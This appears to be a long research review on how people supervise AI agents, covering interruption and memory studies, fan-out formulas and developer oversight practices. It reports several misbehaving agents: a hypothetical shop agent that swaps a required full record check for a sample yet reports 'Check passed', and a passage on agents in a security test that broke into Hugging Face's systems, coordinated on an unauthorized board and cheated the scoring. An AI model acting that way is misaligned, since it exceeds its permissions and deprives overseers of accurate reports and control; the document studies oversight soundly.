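Interference comes from goals that the person has finished or set aside. Memories of these goals fade gradually, so they compete with the current goal, and whichever memory is most active comes to mind. Concentrating harder on every goal doesn't solve the problem, because each goal then interferes more with the next. Altmann and Trafton calculated that when a new goal arrives every seven seconds, concentrating on each for about one or two seconds is best. Three seconds made the current goal stronger but left it less distinct from the old ones.

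A cue is anything the person sees or thinks of that they associate with the goal, and it adds to the goal's activation. If a cue added 1.5 units after 20 minutes, the manager would be about as likely to retrieve the intention as after one minute without the cue. For a cue to work, the person must have had it and the goal in mind together before turning away, and must notice the cue again on returning.

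The puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a person moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People have to set aside the goal of moving the largest disk while they clear the smaller ones out of the way. Altmann and Trafton compared their model with existing data on how long each move took. On moves that required planning, people spent about 2.4 seconds per goal with either four or five disks. That was enough for the predicted one or two seconds of strengthening, plus some time to work out the next goal. Altmann and Trafton call this a ballpark prediction, and many other models could probably accommodate it.

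Later experiments interrupted people directly. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, by Hodgetts and Jones, reports that people solving similar simple problems were slower to retrieve a suspended goal after an unexpected interruption, and that the delay grew with the interruption's length and complexity. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, by Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, reports the same two effects in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. The effect of length depended on how demanding the interruption was, which suggests that people rehearse their goal when an interruption leaves them enough attention to do so. By this reasoning, an overseer who makes tea while the agent works should remember more than one who takes a difficult phone call.

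Some interruptions come with a warning, as when a phone rings for a few seconds before the conversation starts. Altmann and Trafton predicted that people could use this gap to link their goal to something they would see on returning. In 2003 Trafton and colleagues found that people who had an eight-second warning resumed their task faster than people interrupted without one. Overseers often choose when to leave, so they could form such a link before they go. For example, a manager might look at the line "Step 9: delete old table" and think "not without the full check", and the approval request may later bring that thought back. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends Altmann and Trafton's model to show how seeing something can bring back an intention to act later.

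The model also suggests that people easily forget a small step that comes after the main goal, such as taking the original out of the photocopier. The main goal helps people remember the last step, but this help weakens once the goal is met. Dealing with the nine customer records that the shop's agent put aside is a step of this kind. When the agent reports that the migration has finished, the manager has less to remind them that the side file is still there.

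### What an interruption of a few seconds can do

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Zachary Hambrick studied how people lose their place in a sequence. They gave 300 people a task with seven steps, whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. At each step people saw a letter and a digit and answered a different question about them, such as whether the letter was a vowel or the digit was even. They had to remember which step came next, because the screen didn't show it. From time to time they had to stop and type some letters before continuing.

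Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step took, doubled the rate at which people did the wrong step next. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People were more likely to repeat a step or skip ahead after an interruption, but they answered the question at each step as accurately as before.

The baseline rate of these errors was low, and a screen showing the current step would have prevented most of them. Nearly every agent has such a display, so an overseer is unlikely to mistake step 9 for step 7. But an overseer also keeps their place in sequences the agent's screen doesn't show, such as a mental list of things to verify. A manager who has checked the backup and is about to check the invoicing system might spend four seconds reading a colleague's message and come back believing they had checked both.

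### How programmers resume their work

Laboratory studies use short interruptions and simple tasks. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied real work, analysing about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveying 414 programmers about how they return to unfinished work.

Programmers returning to their work began editing within a minute in only about 10% of sessions, and edited without first looking at other parts of the program in only 7%. In most sessions they looked through the code first, apparently to remember what they had been doing. The recordings don't show what the programmers were thinking, so some of this browsing may instead have been preparation for the next piece of work.

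In the survey, programmers described the cues they leave for themselves. Some write notes, and others deliberately leave an error where they stopped in the code, so that the program won't run until they come back to it. They also compare the current code with an earlier version to see what they changed, usually when easier methods have failed. These habits fit Altmann and Trafton's account well. The deliberate error is an especially good cue because the programmer creates it while thinking about the unfinished work and can hardly avoid seeing it later.

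The experts in this study needed time to find their place when they returned to code, even though they had mostly written or changed it themselves and it was just as they had left it.

### Coming back to an agent after 20 minutes

An agent keeps working while its overseer looks away, so an overseer who returns has forgotten some things and remembers others that are no longer true. In nearly all the experiments on interruption, the task stayed as the person had left it, so anything they remembered was still true. The interruption studies described here did not involve agents, so the claim about overseers is an inference from other tasks.

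Suppose the shop manager leaves while the agent is on step 7 of the 12-step migration. The manager knows that step 8 is a full check of all 40,000 records. Twenty minutes later the agent is waiting at step 9 with its message, "Check passed (1,000 records). Delete the old customer table?" The manager's knowledge might compare with the facts as follows:

| What the manager remembers | What is true now | Does the request correct it? |
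|---|---|---|
| The agent is on step 7 | It has finished steps 7 and 8 | Yes |
| Step 8 checks every record | The agent checked a sample | Only if the manager notices the number |
| Nothing about step 4 | Every customer has a new number, and only the old table has the old ones | No |
| The old table must stay until a full check has passed | This is still so, and no full check has taken place | No |

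In the third row, the manager has forgotten something but may notice the gap and look it up. The second row is more dangerous because the manager has a definite memory that used to be accurate, and it may come to mind quickly, like the old values in the keeping-track experiments.

Altmann and Trafton's simulation of the Tower of Hanoi sometimes retrieved a "stale" goal, one it had already achieved. This did little harm, because the disk was visibly already on the goal's target peg, and the simulation then searched for another goal. An agent's screen often doesn't contradict an overseer's out-of-date memory in this way, since a full check and a sample check can both appear as "step 8: done".

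Cues cannot fix this either. The phrase "old customer table" in the request may well remind the manager of the instruction to keep that table, but no cue can remind the manager of the agent's decision to use a sample, because the agent made it after the manager left. Preparing before leaving has the same limit, since the manager can link an intention only to a step that is already in the plan. If the agent adds a step ten minutes later, the manager can learn about it only by reading about it.

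If the agent keeps working while the overseer catches up on its log, the overseer must also read the entries it adds in the meantime. Suppose the agent acts every 15 seconds, which leaves a backlog of 80 entries after 20 minutes, and the manager takes five seconds to read each one. The manager reads 12 entries a minute while the agent adds four, so the backlog shrinks by eight a minute and takes ten minutes to clear. Someone who reads r entries a minute while an agent adds a entries a minute needs B/(r − a) minutes to clear a backlog of B entries. If the agent acts every five seconds, it adds entries as fast as the manager can read them, and the backlog never shrinks.

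An agent that has stopped to wait for approval doesn't add to the backlog, and the manager could read the 80 entries in just under seven minutes. Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves a quarter of an hour or more, but most people would expect to spend much less than seven minutes on a yes-or-no question. Working out what the entries mean together would take additional time.

Staying at the screen for the whole 20 minutes might not have been much better. Endsley and Kiris found that people who let the system decide still took in the facts but understood less of what they meant. A tired or bored watcher would also take in fewer facts. A manager who comes back, leaves the agent paused and reads the log to answer a specific question could understand the migration better than one who half-watched all of it. An experiment could test this by giving both managers the same approval request and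 comparing their answers.

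## How many agents can one person follow?

A manager who leaves one agent alone for 20 minutes may well supervise another in the meantime. Many software developers already work this way, often with about three agents at once. Researchers have been studying how many robots one person can run since the early 2000s. Their formulas give an upper limit on how many machines a person can keep working, but someone might keep six agents working without knowing what any of them has changed.

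### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can supervise before performance suffers. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it.

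If neglect time is NT and interaction time is IT, each robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. The person has no time left when these fractions add up to one, so

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each of the shop manager's agents works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. During those 10 minutes the manager can deal with five other agents, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six. A car needs almost constant steering, so its neglect time is close to zero and one person can drive only one at a time.

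Agents that can work alone for longer don't necessarily raise this number. If the manager's agents worked for 20 minutes at a time but left a longer trace that took 4 minutes to understand, the fan-out would still be six. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person would gain nothing.

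Neglect time also depends on how the researcher measures performance. A robot can look effective because it is moving quickly towards its target, even as it enters a dead end that it will have to back out of. The shop's agent also looked effective when it replaced the full check with a sample, because it was moving quickly through its list of steps. The manager's agents may have a long neglect time if the term means how long an agent stays busy. It could be much shorter if the term means how long an agent works before doing something the manager would have stopped, and the manager can't know that time in advance.

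Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction with robots into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. A person with several robots has to hold each one's state, abilities and control settings in working memory. Software can choose the next robot, but Olsen and Goodrich argue from design, not measurement, that the person may then take longer to understand the situation because they don't know why the software chose that robot.

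### Races with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula. They first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until the robots stopped making progress, but this overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. People redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short journeys because they didn't trust it with long ones. So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided it by interaction time to get fan-out.

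Eight people at a time then raced each other for prizes. Each had 18 robots with which to find 10 targets in a maze, and the researchers counted how many robots were active on average:

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

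Smarter robots and easier mazes both increased fan-out, as the formula predicts. The low-resolution screen showed only part of the maze, so people had to scroll. That alone reduced the number of active planning robots from about five to four.

Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. In the races with the full maze on screen, the result did not differ significantly between robot types. They took this as support for the formula, since everyone used the same controls. This support is weaker than it seems because, if every period of activity starts with a command, the division gives the average time between commands, whether the person spent that time thinking about a robot or not paying attention. In earlier tests without prizes, some students ran few robots although the videotapes showed they could easily have run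 more.

The researchers tested the robots at different speeds. With slow robots of the bouncing type, people kept 4.4 active and the calculated effort per interaction was 3.5. With the fastest ones, they kept 1.6 active and the effort fell to 2.5. Olsen and Wood think each interaction takes more effort when there are more robots to monitor and switch between. If so, someone who measures interaction time with one agent and puts it into the formula will overestimate how many agents they can supervise.

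### Time lost before anyone notices

A machine that needs attention may have to wait for it, either because the person is busy with another machine or because the person hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula. (UAVs are unmanned aircraft. Paul Mitchell, the second author, is not the Mitchell who wrote the position paper on agents.) Their version is

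fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the time a machine spends waiting in queues plus the time it spends waiting because the person has lost situation awareness.

Suppose the manager's agents still work for 10 minutes and need 2 minutes of attention, but the manager also takes 3 minutes each time to work out again what the agent is doing. The fan-out falls from six to 10/(2 + 3) + 1, or three. Cummings and Mitchell count those 3 minutes as part of interaction time, and count time lost to lack of awareness only until the person notices the problem. The fan-out is three either way, because interaction time and lost-awareness time are both in the denominator.

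Queues also reduce the number of agents one manager can handle. The simple formula gives six only if each agent needs attention just as the manager finishes with the last one. If the working and interaction times instead vary at random around 10 and 2 minutes (with an exponential distribution, the usual textbook assumption), each of four agents waits about 1.3 minutes on average for the manager, and the formula gives 10/(2 + 1.3) + 1, or about four. With six agents, the average wait rises to about 2.9 minutes, longer than the interaction itself. Four is also about the limit if the manager needs some slack. Earlier studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that people do significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time, and six agents would keep the manager busy all the time if no agent ever had to wait.

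To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some piloting experience, each supervise four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The aircraft followed preset plans, which people had to change when something unexpected happened, as it did seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Three people used each of four decision aids, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

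Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Waits from this cause averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits caused by queues. Including all waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% even with the most automated decision aid, which left people much less to do, and by up to 67% with the others.

One of the other aids highlighted busy periods in the next 15 minutes and suggested changes to the schedule. People became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the harder session they lost more time to unnoticed problems than people using the most automated system. An overseer could make the same mistake by improving one agent's plan while another waits.

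The figure for lost awareness is probably too high, because Cummings and Mitchell counted awareness as lost whenever an aircraft needed attention and the person was not using the controls at all. Someone who had seen the problem and was studying the map to solve it would have counted as unaware. The exact percentages are also unreliable because only three people used each decision aid. The paper presents its formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes that older fan-out models are often inaccurate and too optimistic, partly because their variables do not separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

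Another weakness of the formula for agents is that it treats every unnoticed problem as lost time. That is right for an agent that has stopped to ask a question, but an agent that has made a mistake without realizing it keeps going, and the harm depends on what it does before someone notices.

### When one agent's work affects another's

Cummings and Mitchell assume the machines are identical and independent, so the person can deal with each one separately. Agents working for the same business or on the same program often aren't independent. Suppose the shop manager has a second agent updating the invoicing system while the first one moves the customer records. If the first agent gives every customer a new number, the second may keep using the old ones. Each trace looks sensible on its own, and neither agent has a reason to ask for help. To catch the problem, the manager has to remember a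 fact from one trace while reading the other.

The number of possible conflicts of this kind grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents make three pairs, and six make 15. The agents in most pairs may not affect each other, but the manager has to know which ones do.

Using identical agents has mixed effects. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person who switches between different kinds of robot has to recall what each kind can do, which isn't necessary when the agents are identical. But people in the keeping-track experiments easily confused values of the same kind. An overseer with six copies of one agent may know how they work and still forget which one skipped a check.

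### How developers manage several agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervise several language-model agents at once. In June 2026 the team, based mainly at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 researchers and developers from their own organization who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at a time. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who also sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud agents.

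People mainly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One interviewee compared this to the old joke about programmers idling while their code compiles, but said that with five or six agents they had no idle time because they were nearly always answering questions or redirecting something.

All 14 described coordinating and monitoring as a burden. One said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" (Microsoft's coding assistant) in one window by the time they came back from another. That is one person's account, but it fits a survey of the 16 developers who later tested the team's software. Eleven struggled to recall what a session had already accomplished, 15 had difficulty reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status.

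Long and colleagues identified five practices from the interviews, which they call PILOT: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Developers planned by breaking a large goal into smaller tasks and preparing the files, limits and success criteria each agent would need. They often chose one main task to follow closely and others to check later. They isolated agents by giving them separate parts of the code, so that two agents wouldn't change the same file. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

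Seven of the 14 developers kept text logs of decisions, attempts and remaining work, which they could read when they returned and give to the next agent. Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, although small windows hid the details. To decide which agent needed attention first, developers looked for four signs: an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response.

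Isolation is meant to satisfy the fan-out formula's assumption of independence. The other practices mostly reduce how much the developer has to remember or how long an agent waits. None of the five is a way to judge the quality of an agent's work.

### What happened when they had a better display

Long and colleagues then built software, also called ParallelPilot, to support these practices. Before work starts, it shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. While the agents work, it records their activity and writes short summaries. A dashboard shows each agent's status, and an agent's card blinks when the agent asks a question, hits an error or stops making progress.

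In August 2026, sixteen developers each worked on two small programming projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Both times they could use GitHub Copilot, open as many sessions as they liked and spread them over three screens. They had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (written descriptions of changes to make). The team varied the order and which project used ParallelPilot, so that neither could explain the result. The developers then rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7.

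| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
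| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The last column corrects for the study's roughly 25 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. After that correction, the rating for knowing what each agent was working on just missed the usual threshold for significance (0.057 against a limit of 0.05).

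A study of 16 people could easily miss a small improvement in control. But their ratings for noticing when an agent needed them rose by more than two and a half points, so any gain in control was probably much smaller. Nine developers said ParallelPilot made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output, four said verifying was easier with it, and three said it was easier without it.

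The dashboard seems to have reduced one part of the extended formula, the time that agents waited for someone to notice them. It may have helped less with the part of interaction that requires understanding what an agent has done. Some developers said that checking each session by hand had kept its details fresh in their minds, and that they did this less once the dashboard tracked progress for them. One described it as "giving up my internal representation". Endsley and Kiris found a similar effect when people received answers from a machine instead of working them out, but the evidence about the dashboard comes from interviews, and nobody tested how well developers understood the code.

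The increase in speed also calls for some caution. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, but they did not systematically check the quality of the changes. The developers did not have to review them either, so someone who quickly accepted poor work would have scored well. There were only six tickets, so the study could not measure how many more the fastest developers could have completed. Long and colleagues add that in a 20-minute session, people can remember things they would forget in a longer one.

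Better planning may explain more of the speed gain than better monitoring. Developers whose coordination ratings improved most also tended to gain most in speed and tickets completed. Improvements in monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient but had no detectable link to output. These were exploratory correlations among 16 people, and the study tested the software only as a whole. Still, a tool that keeps two agents from changing the same file would plausibly save time even if nobody looked at its dashboard.

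### How much one person can read

Agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite *TraceLab*, a 2026 study which found that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens per second. (A token is the unit of text a language model handles, about three-quarters of an English word.) They also cite a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert that puts adults' average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second. An agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three agents writing at once produce text 19 to 26 times as fast as their overseer can read it.

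This comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways, because agents often pause while a tool runs and much of what they write isn't worth reading. But code usually takes longer to read than prose.

According to Long and colleagues, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, those words take more than 13 minutes to read. If an agent works for 10 minutes and its overseer then reads for 13, the simple formula gives a fan-out of less than two. An overseer supervising three agents at this pace has to leave most of the agents' output unread.

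One person cannot read everything that a very large group of agents writes, even by doing nothing else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had coordinated the attack through a shared message board that nobody had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR. According to Greenblatt's post of the same name (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

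Reading 70,000 messages at 10 seconds each takes about 194 hours. A week has only 168 hours, so one person reading day and night would still have fallen behind. Four people each reading eight hours a day could have kept up with the messages, but not with the agents' separate records of their own work.

These agents were also much less independent than they seemed. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. An overseer who judged each agent separately could have missed this cooperation. Reading a few traces closely and checking where the messages were going might have been enough to reveal it, and would have taken far less than 194 hours.

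## How do people supervise agents in practice?

Software developers, who use agents more than any other profession, rarely follow an agent's plan step by step. They put most of their effort into writing instructions beforehand and reviewing the work afterwards, and they use shortcuts for much of the review. The evidence comes from interviews, short observed sessions, online discussions and one company's usage data. None of these sources tested what an overseer knew at a given moment.

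### Before, during and after a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of the developers used agents several times a week or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, and let them explain what oversight meant to them.

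Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits on what it could do, a step the paper calls a priori control. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another constantly revised a file of standing instructions, and others used the default settings. In co-planning, the next step, developers worked out the approach with the agent. They went back and forth over a draft plan, sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves, and split the work into parts small enough to test separately.

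Developers could watch the agent's reasoning and actions during the run, but they seldom did. Most never chose to look at the reasoning, and the others only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Two developers found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

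Developers talked most about post hoc review, or checking the agent's work after it finishes. How closely they checked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues working on the larger system relied on him to know exactly what his code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't monitor their agents because the tasks were small. For production software, the developers usually delegated jobs that an agent could finish quickly. One developer said these typically took "a few dozen seconds to a minute", while two described runs of 15 to 25 minutes. It is reasonable to leave a one-minute run unwatched and read the result, but the shop manager's migration takes more than two hours and includes a deletion that the manager can't undo.

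### Four shortcuts in review

The developers found agents' code hard to review because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while changing a font size because she first had to understand the code around it. They also had to do another full review after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

The developers coped by using four shortcuts, each of which let them look at something easier instead of what they would otherwise have had to track. The researchers didn't check the developers' code for errors, so the interviews are good evidence of the effort the shortcuts save, but not of how often the shortcuts fail.

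Several developers treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. An overseer who assumes that every step happened as written doesn't have to track the execution state, but will miss departures from the plan and decisions that the plan left open. The shop manager's plan listed a full check of 40,000 records, but the agent checked only 1,000, and the manager couldn't have discovered this by rereading the plan. Developers who relied on plans had often worked hard on them, which is a good reason to trust the plan but not to assume that the agent followed it.

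Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. An overseer who relies on tests doesn't have to remember which files the agent changed or work out how the new code operates. One developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the designers wanted. That is hard to achieve, because someone has to foresee everything that could go wrong. A test that counts the records in the shop's new database would pass even though every customer had a new number, and the error would be missed unless somebody had also thought to test the numbers. Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker still, because an agent that has misunderstood a request can build the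 same misunderstanding into the test.

Skimming was another common method. Developers glanced over the changed files, the agent's reasoning or its closing summary, and expected problems to stand out. One read through the names of new functions and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. An overseer who skims doesn't have to keep the details of a run in mind, only recognize something odd when they see it. Skimming works less well when the mistake looks normal or when something is missing. The log entry "Sample check, 1,000 records, no errors" looks like good news to anyone who has forgotten that the check was supposed to cover every record. Someone who reads 10 of 80 log entries at random also has only a one in eight chance of seeing that entry.

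The same developer checked that the agent's work matched the reasons it gave. This check would catch an agent that did something different from what it announced, but not one that explained a bad decision and then carried it out.

When the subject was unfamiliar, developers tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". An overseer who trusts the agent doesn't have to learn the subject well enough to foresee the consequences of each choice, but a newcomer won't notice mistakes that take expertise to spot.

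Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But agents trained on similar material may well make similar errors, and neither will have any information the developer leaves out of the prompt.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to review everything, so people settle for supervision that is good enough. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. They reached their joint view by going back to the developers' reasons for using them. Those reasons can explain why someone takes a shortcut but can't establish that it is safe, and the paper leaves open which shortcuts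 people should keep.

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about the same habits. They accept that shortcuts are practical but expect them to lead to "suboptimal control" of agents. Passi co-wrote both papers, and the two judgements are compatible, since a shortcut can be unavoidable and still let serious errors through.

### The missing evidence about memory

Mitchell and colleagues cite only this interview study for their claim that overseeing an agent puts a load on working memory that current interfaces aren't designed to support. The study did not measure working memory. Its interview guide covers how developers chose, limited and tested their agents, and contains no question about how much they could remember. One developer did complain about his agent's short-term memory, saying it would make an important technical decision and forget it hours later.

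The small tasks also weaken the claim. A person has little to keep track of in a one-minute run, so most of these developers were not doing the kind of work that should be hardest to keep track of. Dhanorkar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and call for research on longer, more complex tasks.

The interviews do support the narrower conclusion that experienced developers are slow to understand code they didn't write, even when all of it is on the screen, so part of their difficulty is comprehension. They also know little about how their agents work and have reason to doubt what the agents report. One developer estimated that his agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

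The interviews also suggest that developers don't keep track of all the goals, execution state and prior actions that Mitchell and colleagues consider necessary. There are at least two possible explanations. Developers may have tried to track everything and found it too much, or they may never have needed to because the tasks were short and easy to check afterwards. One developer's account fits the first explanation better. He said he couldn't practically watch and criticize every step if he had to move fast, so he began writing detailed specifications instead. But his complaint was about a lack of time, so it doesn't show that he had trouble keeping everything in mind.

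### From five stages to seven

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, also watched people work. Nineteen developers shared their screens for about 40 minutes while they supervised agents on tasks from their own projects and explained what they were thinking. Afterwards, each drew a diagram of how they supervise.

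The researchers used the diagrams and their observations to revise a classic account of supervising automation by Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1964 experiment in which students consulted a control panel. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor of an autopilot or an industrial robot plans the task, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Park and colleagues replaced these five stages with seven:

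| Sheridan's stages | Stages with coding agents | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then Teach | Plan | The agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so writing the plan is also the first instruction |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers watch some of the time, do something else the rest of the time, and assess the finished work separately |
| Intervene | Teach, Manual Fix | Developers either tell the agent what to correct or correct it themselves |
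| Learn | Update Assets | Developers write what they have learned into files that guide the agent next time |

Many of these developers routinely waited while the agent worked. One used the time to start planning another task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan's account has no separate stage for waiting.

In Sheridan's account, the supervisor understands the machine better after each task. A developer who adds a rule to the agent's instruction file saves the lesson for next time without having to remember it. This is useful as long as the agent follows the file, but the developer's understanding of the agent may improve less as a result.

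The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. People probably also pay more attention to the agent than usual when they know they are being watched and have been asked to talk about what they are doing. This could be why monitoring is more prominent in this study than in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues.

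### Moving the effort elsewhere

Park and colleagues then applied their seven stages to 102 Reddit threads posted between May and August 2026. In the first 30 threads they read, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review and only 73 were about monitoring. This difference fits what the interviewed developers said, though how often people write about an activity may not reflect how often they do it.

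Developers in the threads described three ways of reducing the work of supervision. The first was to put more effort into planning. Some had an agent question them until it could find no more gaps in the plan, and others listed the files it was allowed to change. One developer reported that agents could then run for days without interruption. The second was to have agents supervise each other, for example by having one review another's code and send it back until the reviewer found no more problems. The third was to turn advice they kept repeating into reusable instructions, such as a file of past mistakes, or into automatic checks that run whether or not the agent considers them relevant.

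Planning, reviewing agents and written instructions could each reduce what an overseer has to keep in mind during a run, but all have weaknesses. Planning can't cover decisions that arise only once the work has begun. One of the 19 observed developers said that a plan never captures everything they intend, and that they discover the agent's guesses only when they review the result. A reviewing agent can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. An agent may also ignore written instructions, so some developers preferred automatic checks.

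Nobody has yet shown how well these methods work. Park and colleagues suggest testing whether more planning reduces later corrections and whether reviews by agents improve the code. They chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the people writing in them are probably more interested in the subject than most developers.

Some developers did part of the work themselves to keep understanding it. One periodically rewrote a risky piece of code by hand "just to keep the map in my head". In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 developers before building a coding agent that learns when to consult its user. Twelve also worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. The survey measured worries, so it can't show how much understanding anyone had lost.

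The same developers didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. With fewer check-ins, the overseer has more to catch up on at each one. In the shop's migration, the deletion at step 9 is an obvious milestone, but to judge it, the manager has to know what the agent did in earlier steps and what later steps still need from the old table.

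### What changes with experience

The usage data cover far more people than these studies but show much less about what each person was thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

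More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) The median turn took about 45 seconds, so the short tasks that Dhanorkar's developers described were still typical several months later. But the longest turns were getting longer. One turn in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October and more than 45 minutes in early January.

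These figures could mean that experienced users pay less attention. They look at fewer individual actions, and they still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they "don't intervene much more often" than beginners. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts interruptions per turn. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, their interruption rate of 9% per turn is slightly lower per action than beginners' 5%. In addition, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can often notice without understanding the plan.

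Anthropic interprets the same figures as a shift to selective monitoring. Beginners approve or reject each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, supports this interpretation, since it was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. Doing so requires understanding at least part of what the agent was doing.

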